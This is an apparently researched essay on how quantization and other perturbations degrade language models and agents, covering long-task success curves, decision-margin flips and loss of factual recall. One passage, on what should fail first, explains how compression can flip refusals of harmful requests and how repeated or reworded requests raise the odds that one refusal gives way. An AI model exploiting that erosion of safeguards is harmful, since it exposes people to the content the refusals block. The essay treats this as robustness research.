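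METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgement.

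The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

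METR currently estimates that agents' time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. If the half-life model were right, a perturbation that doubled an agent's hazard would halve its time horizon, undoing about four months of progress at that rate. But METR's figures are for models as released, so they can't be used to estimate how much a perturbation changes the hazard.

### What a success curve cannot show

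Ord's revised view is encouraging because, if the hazard falls during a task, an agent that has survived the early steps is less likely to fail at each later one. But the curve of success against task length can suggest a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall during any individual task.

Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. Average success is 63% at 10 steps, 47% at 20 and 34% at 40. In the first ten steps, 37% of runs fail, but only 25% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten. The hazard appears to fall because most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Ord's 2025 essay mentions this possibility in a footnote.

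*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, with a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, exactly the same success curve can come from a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. A value of k fitted to the curve is only a lower limit on the k within a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard, the fit to the curve gave k = 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord. The data are therefore compatible with a falling hazard but are not evidence for one.

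Repeated runs of the same task can be used to estimate k. Two runs face twice the total risk of one. If the hazard is constant, one run on a task twice as long faces the same risk, so the chance that both runs succeed on a one-hour task should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises with k = 2, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task only about 1.4 times as long. In general, the factor is 2^(1/k).

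Zhao applied this method to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the 2025 data, all five most capable models appeared to have a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten most capable models showed a rising hazard when all tasks were included, but none did when the analysis was limited to tasks that people had timed. The method assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of inherent difficulty as short ones.

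Even then, this reading assumes that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are as hard for the agent as a ten-minute task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Results recorded only at the end of a task usually cannot test it, because success would fall with length whether the later steps are harder or the whole task is harder from the start.

### The same steps in a longer task

To test the prefix assumption, Zhao gave models chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt contains a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and the model has to compute

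x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

for each step k. Every value lies between 0 and 9. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference on those steps came from the longer task around them.

Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before it answers, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48, a loss of 15.5 percentage points on identical steps. Later experiments with new chains found losses of 9.5 to 14 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

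The power formula greatly overestimates success here. Given a success rate of 87% on 24 steps, it predicts 0.87², or about 76%, on 48 steps, but Zhao's published figures imply that Qwen3-8B got at most 22% of the 48-step chains completely right.

The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens. They accounted for about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b. A model may have more trouble finding the right coefficient in a longer list, or may make more mistakes because it writes a longer chain of reasoning. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate returned to that of a short chain.

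These chains are not agent tasks. The full lists were in the prompt from the start, whereas an agent usually receives its inputs gradually through tool calls. Still, the result suggests that raising step accuracy from short tasks to a high power may give a wrong estimate of success on long tasks, for original or perturbed models. If a perturbation especially harms the use of long inputs, two models could perform equally well on a 24-step task but differently on the same 24 steps within a longer task. Zhao did not test perturbed models, so whether this happens is an open question.

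### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula doesn't actually need independent steps. The probability that every step is correct always equals

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_H,

where each factor is the accuracy at that step given that all earlier steps were correct. This holds however strongly mistakes depend on one another. The power formula needs only these factors to be equal, for every step and every task.

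Sinha and colleagues use "self-conditioning" to mean a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its history already contains some. If one mistake is enough to fail the task, self-conditioning cannot lower the success rate, because it only affects runs that have already failed. It matters when the agent can still recover from a mistake, or when the score gives partial credit.

In their experiment, the model receives a dictionary that gives each of many common words a value between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model has to add its value to a running total. The model needs neither a plan nor outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out simple instructions. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of a flawless run fall below 50% within 15 turns. With a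 constant step accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of planted mistakes in the history and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a completely correct history, the smaller models still became less accurate, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When the history contained mistakes, the large models became less accurate too, so size does not prevent self-conditioning.

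Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were no less accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain why the errors did not lower their accuracy. Limiting a model without reasoning to its most recent turns also reduced the effect of earlier errors. This works for a running sum, where only the last total matters, but an agent that loses its early history may no longer have the user's request.

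Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled it. These judgements about why runs failed are much weaker evidence than the experiments with controlled histories.

Real agents make mistakes in clusters. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors at different steps were correlated in runs of up to 50 steps. For a given average number of mistakes, clustering makes flawless runs more common. If an agent makes one mistake per 100 steps on average and the mistakes are independent, 37% of 100-step runs have none. If the same number of mistakes come in bursts of five, about 82% of the runs have none. The formula should therefore use accuracy up to the first mistake, not average accuracy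 over all the steps in a run.

### Mistakes the agent can undo

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, applied the no-recovery argument to single tokens in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates each token from the text so far. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

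The arithmetic is correct, but e should count only the mistakes that permanently ruin the answer, and their rate can be very low. A model that reasons before it answers can write a wrong intermediate result and then correct it. Many tokens also have harmless alternatives, such as a different word with the same meaning.

Published results give an idea of how low the rate of unrepaired mistakes must be for a model to succeed on long tasks. On Zhao's 24-step chains, Qwen3-8B wrote about 144 tokens per step, roughly 3,500 in total. A success rate of 87% implies that about 0.004% of tokens contained a mistake that ruined the answer. Sinha and colleagues also tested a version of the running sum in which the model had to add all the values in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 values and still be right at least 80% of the time, which implies about one unrepaired mistake per 10,000 additions. DeepSeek-V3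 could not manage more than six additions when it had to answer directly, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed over 100.

Any model that made task-ruining mistakes at a constant rate would fail if the task were long enough. But the rate doesn't have to be constant in tasks where the agent can find and undo its mistakes.

A perturbation that slightly weakens both accuracy and recovery can still do a lot of harm in such tasks. Suppose the original model makes a mistake on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of them, while the perturbed copy makes a mistake on 6% and repairs 70%. The rate of unrepaired mistakes rises from 1% to 1.8% of steps, and the task length the model can complete half the time falls from 69 steps to 38.

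### Decay measured in steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoids the problem of human time by setting the number of steps directly. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. The models whose sizes are public range from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. In three of the tasks, the model follows a sequence of instructions to update account balances, track a variable or edit text. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one item at a time, each of which reveals the next. A program checks every answer exactly.

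Mittal compared three shapes for the decline of success with length: the power formula, a sudden drop at some threshold, and a straight line. The power formula fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but the best of three shapes may still fit badly. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 100% of runs with 4 steps, 87% with 8 and 13% with 16. A constant step accuracy that gives 87% at 8 steps would give 76% at 16, so this decline looks much more like a threshold.

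Step accuracy also fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard. However, the average seems to include steps after the first mistake, and Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered, so the decline could mean only that more runs had already gone wrong by the last third.

The study also tries to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of text length. In the normal version of the three instruction tasks, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In a compressed version, it received the same instructions but kept only a summary of the current state and its most recent history. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 per doubling of the horizon in the compressed version, compared with 0.44 in the normal version. When the model received all the instructions in one prompt, performance started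 lower but declined at about the normal rate, 0.40 per doubling.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline. The result shows that cutting an agent's history can make it perform worse. But the compressed version removed the model's own earlier work as well as shortening the text, so the result doesn't show that length is harmless. In Zhao's experiments, longer lists made the same steps harder, which suggests that length can hurt performance. Sinha and colleagues found that a shorter history helped in their running sum task. The content a developer removes from the history probably matters more than the amount.

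All nine of Mittal's models date from 2025 or earlier, and several were small or low-cost even then. Their collapse within 16 steps is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The study is more useful for testing how success declines over successive steps than for measuring how many steps current agents can complete.

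Averages are risky in this kind of argument. Mittal, for example, reports a mean step accuracy of 0.61 and says the power formula then predicts 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is only 1.9%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The paper does not explain the difference. Mittal most likely calculated a prediction for each model and task and then averaged the predictions.

The same effect appears if a model has a step accuracy of 100% on half of its tasks and 22% on the other half. Its mean step accuracy is 61%, but its success rate is about 50% at both 8 and 100 steps because the model never fails on the easy half. Mittal's projections fall more and more slowly as the horizon grows, as expected for an average over very different tasks.

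The same effect changes how a perturbation affects long tasks. If the perturbation lowers step accuracy from 99% to 98% on every task, success at 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%. If it leaves half of the tasks untouched and lowers step accuracy to 97% on the other half, mean step accuracy is still 98%, but success falls only to 21%. Success stays at 37% on the untouched tasks and falls below 5% on the others.

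## Which decisions a perturbation changes

The same perturbation can severely harm performance on one task and leave another unaffected because some decisions are much easier to change than others. A decision is any choice among options that a model scores, such as the next token, the answer to a multiple-choice question or the tool to call. The decision margin is the gap between the scores of the chosen option and the runner-up. In the example about Australia's capital, the perturbation cut the margin of "Canberra" over "Sydney" from 2.0 to 1.3. A flip is a decision that differs between the original model and the perturbed copy, whether for better or worse.

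"Canberra" kept the highest score because "Sydney" gained only 0.7 on it. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) states that the runner-up overtakes the chosen option exactly when it gains more on it than the margin between their scores. The choice therefore cannot change if every option's score moves by less than half that margin.

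### How likely a flip is

In a rounded copy, the weights and the input fully determine how far each score shifts, but across many decisions the shifts look random. The additive-noise account treats the change in a margin as a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. A decision with margin m flips if the change is below −m, which has probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An exact tie flips half the time. A margin of s flips about 16% of the time, a margin of 2s about 2.3%, and a margin of 3s about 0.13%. Tripling a margin from s to 3s thus makes a flip more than 100 times less likely.

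Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can pick the better one or train another model on the scores. They covered 30 combinations of a reward model and a 4-bit rounding method, and measured s from the changes in the margins without looking at the flips. In every combination, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2s. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30, typically by 20% to 45%, and they could not explain why. The formula was less accurate for ordinary language models used to judge between two answers. One judge flipped 37.6% of its decisions where the formula predicted 23.6%, because even decisions with margins of 3s to 5s sometimes flipped.

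The formula also fits diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), 47% of near ties flipped in one model and 51% in another. A bell curve with one fitted value of s differed from the observed flip rates by 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average.

Confident decisions rarely flip. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied models that only pick among given options. For one of them, the original's top probability was below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions contained 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the number format. One 4-bit copy also changed its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. A rate of about 0.06% hardly matters on a test, but an agent making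 1,000 equally confident decisions would have about a 45% chance of at least one flip if flips were independent.

### Where the near ties are

The overall flip rate depends on how many decisions lie close to a tie. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derives that, for small perturbations, the flip rate is about half the average size of the change in margin, multiplied by the density of margins near zero. If 10% of decisions have margins between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and the average change is 0.4 in either direction, about 0.1 × 0.4 / 2 = 2% of decisions flip.

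Larger models tend to have fewer near ties relative to their noise. Shewale and colleagues found that 25% of margins were below 2s in a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 7% in one with 8 billion. The flip rate on a standard benchmark fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

A perturbation can change more decisions when the inputs are unfamiliar. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, rounded the weights of Laya, a small model that reads a question and picks one of several named options. Its margins were below 1 for 4% of decisions on questions like those in its training and 59% of decisions on questions from public exams. Rounding to 4 bits flipped 4.3% of the familiar decisions and 21.4% of the unfamiliar ones. This is an extreme case because Laya was close to guessing on the exams, but it suggests that distribution shift and quantization can do more damage together than either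 does alone. A developer who tests a 4-bit agent only on familiar tasks could miss this effect.

The earlier bound on the difference between two models' success rates adds up the total variation distance at each action, and Felicio's results also connect this distance to flips. Across 802 copies of 19 models, perturbed in nine ways that included rounding, weight noise and layer removal, the median ratio of the flip rate to the average total variation distance was 1.05. For a choice between two options, the two quantities are equal under small changes if margins are spread evenly near zero. But when Khan and Tiwari removed layers from Laya, its probabilities changed a lot while most of its top choices stayed the same.

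### Noise, shrinkage or a downward shift

The additive-noise account assumes that a perturbation narrows margins as often as it widens them. Felicio checked this for near ties in 372 cases and found that a median of 50.4% of the changes went toward a flip.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama propose a different account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). As Khan and Tiwari summarise it, quantization turns a margin m into roughly

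m′ = c × m + b,

with c usually below 1, so wide margins lose the most in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues use this line to predict the flip rates of 16 language models.

Shrinkage alone cannot flip a decision. With c = 0.8 and b = 0, a margin of 2.0 becomes 1.6 and the same option stays on top. But shrinkage makes decisions easier for noise to flip. With the same c, a decision with margin s flips 21% of the time instead of 16%, and one with margin 3s flips 0.8% of the time instead of 0.13%, a sixfold increase. If most of an agent's decisions have wide margins, shrinkage could harm long runs much more than the additive account predicts.

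Khan and Tiwari found a downward shift in Laya, not the shrinkage they were looking for. As precision fell from 8 bits to 3, c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while the average margin fell by a constant that grew from 0.02 to 1.23. The noise around the fitted line also grew, from 0.14 to 2.47. The line predicted flip rates on new items to within 1.3 points.

Part of this shift may come from the measurement, which compared the original model's choice with whichever rival scored highest after rounding. If two rivals tie for second place and each receives independent noise that averages zero, the higher of their two scores rises by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. Felicio compared the same two tokens before and after the perturbation, which avoids this effect and may explain why Felicio found no downward tendency.

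Other evidence is mixed. Shewale and colleagues saw shrinkage in reward models after round-to-nearest quantization, but adding shrinkage and a shift to the noise formula improved its predictions in only 17 of the 30 combinations. *HiFA4* (2026) reports that with a 4-bit version of attention, the part of a model that looks up earlier text, margins narrowed even on questions that every version of the model answered correctly. A copy can therefore lose some of its protection against further noise before its accuracy changes.

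Additive noise is a reasonable starting point for language models, given how many models and perturbations Felicio covered. Every account predicts that decisions with thin margins flip first. The accounts differ most on decisions with wide margins, and a long run contains many of those.

### Why accuracy can stay flat

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. The model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell by only 0.43 points, but 8.3% to 12.7% of its next-token choices changed, depending on the text.

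They also explain why rounding didn't do more damage. Rounding changed the weights of the trained model and an untrained version by about the same amount, but the error in the final internal state was 5.5 times larger in the untrained version. In the trained model, the error each layer adds tends to partly cancel the error from earlier layers. The output layer then turns the error that is left into only slight changes in the scores of the top-ranked tokens. Many of the remaining flips are probably harmless changes of wording.

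A perturbation can flip decisions from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these changes can cancel out in the accuracy score. In one of Shewale and colleagues' reward models, 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy from 88.41% to 88.38% on 2,985 comparisons but changed 119 decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. The original model got about 2,639 comparisons right and 346 wrong, so rounding flipped 2.3% of the right decisions and 17% of the wrong ones. A model's mistakes are often close calls, which makes them easier to flip. Each comparison has only two options, so a wrong decision that flips always becomes right. On a four-option exam, it may change to another wrong answer, so the flips cancel out less completely.

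Harmful and helpful flips aren't guaranteed to cancel out, even with two options. The smallest reward model lost 5.5 points under another 4-bit format, with 265 harmful flips and 101 helpful ones. Shewale and colleagues also had a language model write persuasive wrong solutions to math problems. Round-to-nearest copies of four small reward models made 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones on these solutions.

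In an agent's run, a helpful flip at step 10 does not make up for a harmful one at step 20. Helpful flips raise the success rate only by rescuing runs that would otherwise have failed, and a reliable agent has few of those. If the original model completes 90% of its runs, flips can make any of those runs fail but can rescue at most the other 10%.

A changed decision may also lead to the same result. Shewale and colleagues used a reward model and its 4-bit copy to choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two models chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, partly because of tied scores, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%.

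### The same margins in a test and in a long task

A worked example shows how much the number of decisions matters by itself. Suppose 6% of the questions in a knowledge test have a margin of s and the rest have a margin of 3s. The expected share of answers that flip is

0.06 × 15.9% + 0.94 × 0.13% ≈ 1.1%.

Some of these flips are helpful, so the score may move by less than a point. A 50-step task with the same mixture has three decisions at margin s and 47 at 3s. The chance that none flips is 0.841³ × 0.99865⁴⁷, or about 56%, so about 44% of runs contain at least one flip, even though the perturbation affects each step no more than it affects a test question.

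| Strength of the noise | Flips at the thin margin | Flips at the wide margin | Test answers that flip | Runs with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of s | 2.3% | almost none | 0.14% | 7% |
| s | 15.9% | 0.13% | 1.1% | 44% |
| Twice s | 30.9% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 99% |

At strength s, the few thin-margin decisions account for 88% of the flips. When the noise doubles, the wide-margin decisions start to flip and account for more than three quarters of the flips. A copy can therefore seem only slightly damaged at one level of precision and collapse at the next, even if the noise grows smoothly.

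The 44% estimate assumes that every run contains exactly three thin-margin decisions. If half the decisions were thin-margin in 12% of tasks and none were in the others, the average share would still be 6%, but only about 18% of runs would contain a flip. The calculation also assumes that flips at different steps are independent. But a rounded copy has the same rounding errors at every step, so an agent that makes nearly the same choice ten times may flip all ten or none.

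The example counts one decision per step, but a real step contains many tokens. It also requires margins only up to the first flipped decision. After that, the perturbed copy's margins may be smaller than the original's.

Above all, 44% is the share of runs that change, not the share that fail. To get from flips to failures, let H be the number of decisions, q the average chance of a flip, h the share of flips that are harmful, and r the chance that the agent repairs the damage. The expected number of unrepaired harmful flips per run is then

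H × q × h × (1 − r).

In the example, H × q is 0.54. If half of the flips are harmful and the agent repairs none of them, about 24% of runs contain an unrepaired harmful flip. If it repairs 80% of them, the figure falls to about 5%. The risk grows with the number of decisions, the share that have thin margins (which raises q), and the chance that an error goes unrepaired.

### What should fail first

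Exact multi-step tool use should degrade early as the perturbation grows. It requires many decisions, and a tool name or argument usually has few acceptable alternatives, so a large share of flips are harmful. Brackets and other fixed syntax probably have wide margins, but the choice between two similar tools may not. A flip there selects the next most likely tool, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that quantized agents mostly make more of the tool-name errors the original model already made. If the agent can retry, the final score may not reflect this damage.

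A single refusal involves far fewer decisions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) treats it as one decision with a margin, using the same bell-curve formula. Refusals of plainly harmful requests should hold up well if training has given them wide margins, but if those margins are all about equal, the refusals will fail at about the same noise level. With every margin at 3s, 0.13% of refusals flip, and if the noise triples, 16% do. The paper includes a similar argument, as an intuition and not a proof, for models in which a single layer determines whether to refuse.

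If a user keeps asking, the model has more chances to fail, and it cannot take back a harmful answer. Ten independent refusals with margins of 2s have a 21% chance of at least one flip, compared with 2.3% for a single refusal. If all ten requests are nearly identical, their margins will change by nearly the same amount, and the chance stays close to 2.3%. Rewording a request makes the decisions more independent, and pressure from the user may also narrow the margins.

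The effect on plan coherence is harder to predict. An agent can word and order a good plan in many ways, so most flips should be harmless. But an agent that starts pursuing the wrong subgoal gets no error message, and the mistake may affect everything it does afterwards. Damage to plan coherence should therefore begin later than damage to exact tool use but last longer within a run.

Together, these expectations imply that as a perturbation grows, exact multi-step tool use without retries should fail first, then repeated refusal and plan coherence, and finally factual answers and single refusals of plainly harmful requests. The formula does not determine which of the middle two fails first. This order is an untested inference that rests on guesses about how wide the margins are in each task.

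A fair test would perturb several models at increasing strengths and record the strength at which each kind of task loses, say, 10% of its original score above chance. If single refusals or factual answers regularly reached that point before exact tool use, the predicted order would be wrong. This might only be because their margins were thinner than assumed, which researchers can check by measuring margins in the original model. The margin account itself would be doubtful if decisions with wide margins flipped about as often as those with thin margins, or if longer runs with the same mixture of margins contained no more flips than short ones.

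## Factual knowledge and short reasoning under compression

Studies disagree about whether factual answers withstand perturbation, partly because their tests measure different abilities. Exams like MMLU only require the model to rank four options. Closed-book questions require it to produce the answer from memory, while open-book questions give it a passage that contains the answer.

### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

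Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On seven tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, 8-bit copies kept an average of 99.75% of the original score and 4-bit copies kept 99.36%. Even in the smallest model, 4-bit rounding lowered the MMLU score only from 68.3% to 66.9%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 82.8% to 82.9%.

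On harder tests, with scores corrected for guessing, the 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model lost 2% of its score on an expert-level knowledge exam and 7% on competition mathematics. The difference between these losses may be chance, because one of the 8-bit copies scored almost two points higher than the original on the same mathematics test. Among models that write out long reasoning before answering, 4-bit copies with at least 7 billion parameters kept 97% or more of their average score on three hard reasoning tests, and a 1.5-billion-parameter copy kept 93.5%.

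Careful 4-bit rounding therefore affects knowledge and short reasoning about equally. Kurtić and colleagues tuned their rounding settings, so this result may not hold for less careful rounding. All five researchers list Red Hat AI, which develops compression software, as an affiliation. None of their tests measures whether a model can recall a fact without being given answer options.

Results are worse with default settings. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. Its 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B matched the original on MMLU (61.4%) but scored 71.6% on GSM8K, down from 76.8%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost almost nothing on GSM8K and three points on MATH-500.

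Kurtić and colleagues used GPTQ on the same Llama model and saw no such loss in mathematics. The two teams used different prompts and rounded differently. Kurtić and colleagues chose the range of levels to minimise squared error and used better calibration data, the sample texts GPTQ uses to determine which rounding errors matter. Calibration is probably not the whole explanation, since von Rad and colleagues found no significant benefit from calibrating rounded models on reasoning problems. The gap between knowledge and reasoning at 4 bits seems to depend on the model and the rounding method as much as on the task.

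English exams also understate how much knowledge compression removes. The GPTQ copy that lost nothing on MMLU lost 6.7 points on a 14-language version of the exam and about a tenth of its score on an instruction-following test. An AWQ copy lost 1.8 points on the multilingual exam and nothing on the instruction test.

### Three bits and the number of steps

The difference is much clearer below 4 bits. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to round Llama-3.1-8B to successively fewer bits. The table adds the share of the original score that each copy kept, after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU.

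| Bits | MMLU | Share kept | GSM8K | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 100% | 56.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 95% | 51.3% | 90% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% | 10.2% | 18% |
| 2 | 24.2% | none | 1.0% | 2% |

The 3-bit copy kept most of its multiple-choice knowledge but lost most of its mathematical ability. The number of steps in each mathematics problem could explain the whole gap. A GSM8K problem takes a little over three arithmetic steps on average, and a mistake in any of them usually makes the answer wrong. If compression damages every step equally, the 3-bit copy, which kept 18% of its successes, kept about 59% of its accuracy at each step. The same calculation gives 97% for the 4-bit copy. These figures are close to the 63% and 95% for MMLU, so a single arithmetic step may be no more fragile than a factual answer. The estimate is rough because it averages over easy and hard problems.

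A better test compares problems of different lengths directly. In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the GSM8K test problems by the number of steps in the reference solution and compared Mistral-7B with a 4-bit copy.

| Steps | Problems | Original | 4-bit copy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 427 | 57.4% | 53.4% | 6.9% |
| 3–4 | 663 | 43.0% | 38.0% | 11.6% |
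| 5–6 | 199 | 18.6% | 20.1% | none |
| 7 or more | 30 | 6.7% | 13.3% | none |

The rise from 6.9% to 11.6% does not prove that rounding errors compound from step to step, as Han and colleagues take it to. If errors were independent, the extra steps alone would produce an even larger rise, to about 15%. The samples are also too small to show compounding. The loss grows from 4 to 5 percentage points between the first two groups, but the standard error of each loss is about 3 points if we treat the two models' answers as independent.

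On problems with more than four steps, the copy did slightly better than the original. In the longest group, the copy solved four problems and the original solved two. Han and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model being close to guessing on such problems. This explanation is hard to accept for the group with five or six steps, where the original solved 37 of the 199 problems. The answers are numbers, so guessing would score near zero.

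Their overall accuracies do not show a general loss either. At 4 bits, GSM8K accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 71.0% to 72.9% for the 32B model, and fell from 91.9% to 91.7% for the 72B model. Han and colleagues suggest that rounding noise sometimes helps large models escape repetitive errors, and that a hidden loss per step remains at any size. However, they broke down the results by number of steps only for Mistral-7B. The original 32B model also did worse than the original 14B model, which is odd. Something other than arithmetic, such as answer format, may be affecting these scores.

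The study shows losses in small models. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, fell from 38% to 33% on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The study offers little evidence about how those losses depend on length.

### Does reasoning need more precision?

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, tried to measure how strongly different abilities depend on the number of bits. They sorted 14 benchmarks into memorisation, application and reasoning, then fitted the same formula to each class:

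−ln(accuracy) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ.

Accuracy excludes the part due to guessing. N is the number of parameters, B the number of bits, C the number of calibration texts, and G the number of weights that share a scale. The left side is zero for a perfect score and grows as accuracy falls. The exponent β measures how steeply it grows as bits are removed.

For Qwen3 models, β was −0.96 for memorisation and −1.36 for reasoning. The reasoning value is about 40% larger in magnitude, but this does not mean that reasoning loses 40% more accuracy. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the left side of the equation by 1.25 for memorisation and by 1.37 for reasoning. A copy that scored 60% on both at 4 bits would score about 53% on memorisation and 50% on reasoning at 3 bits.

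The gap almost disappears in the Llama 3 family, where β was −1.60 for memorisation and −1.65 for reasoning, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. The ordering has the same direction in both families, but a 3% difference in the exponent is too small to support the claim by Zhou and colleagues (2025) that it is consistent across them. The Llama fit also used only 42 configurations.

The reasoning class used by Zhou and colleagues may partly measure difficulty. ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has an easy half and a hard half, and they count the easy half as application and the hard half as reasoning.

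They suggest that reasoning needs more precision because rounding noise accumulates along a chain of deductions. But four of their five reasoning benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which they score by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. Only GSM8K requires the model to write a chain of reasoning in which errors could accumulate. A larger exponent for the reasoning benchmarks as a group therefore tells us little about the effect of the chain's length.

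### What happens to a fact at 4 bits and at 2

Compression harms factual recall more than MMLU scores suggest. Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models complete sentences such as "The capital of X is", covering 39 kinds of fact. Llama-3.1-8B completed 7,777 correctly at 16 bits, and its 4-bit copy got 2,116 (27%) of those wrong. Three other models of similar size lost about 12%. These figures leave out any facts that only the compressed copy got right, so overall accuracy may have fallen less.

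The right answer usually stayed among the copy's five highest-scoring tokens. A copy can therefore fail to recall so many facts and still score well on a four-option exam, because the token that outscores the right answer in free recall is often not among the options. Two of the five memorisation benchmarks in the scaling-law study give credit whenever the right answer is in the top five, so they would also miss most of this damage.

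To find out where recall fails, Zhou and colleagues converted the internal state after each of the model's processing layers into token scores. When the 4-bit copy failed, the right answer still emerged in the middle and later layers, but more weakly than in the original, and another token ended up with a higher score. In the 2-bit copy, the right answer never emerged.

Replacing the 4-bit copy's early-layer internal state at the subject of the sentence, such as the country's name, with the state from the original model often restored the answer, so the copy's later layers could still use a good signal. The same replacement did not restore the answer in the 2-bit copy, because its layers could not process even a correct input.

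In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that rounding only Llama's early layers to 2 bits made it lose most of the facts that had survived 4-bit rounding. With the first two of its 32 layers rounded, the model recalled 42% of those facts. With the first six rounded, it recalled 2.5%, even though the remaining layers had their original weights.

Most of the damage at 4 bits was repairable. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, restored 68% of the lost facts in Llama and 67% in Mistral-7B. Zhou and colleagues tested this repair only on lost facts, so it may have made the models lose others. At 2 bits, neither this repair nor a more elaborate correction helped.

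Rounding to 4 bits adds noise to the margin between the right answer and the alternatives, but the model can still choose correctly, whereas standard 2-bit rounding destroys the calculation that makes the right answer competitive. Retesting a 4-bit copy with more questions would give a better estimate of its damage, but that estimate would not reliably predict the damage at 2 bits.

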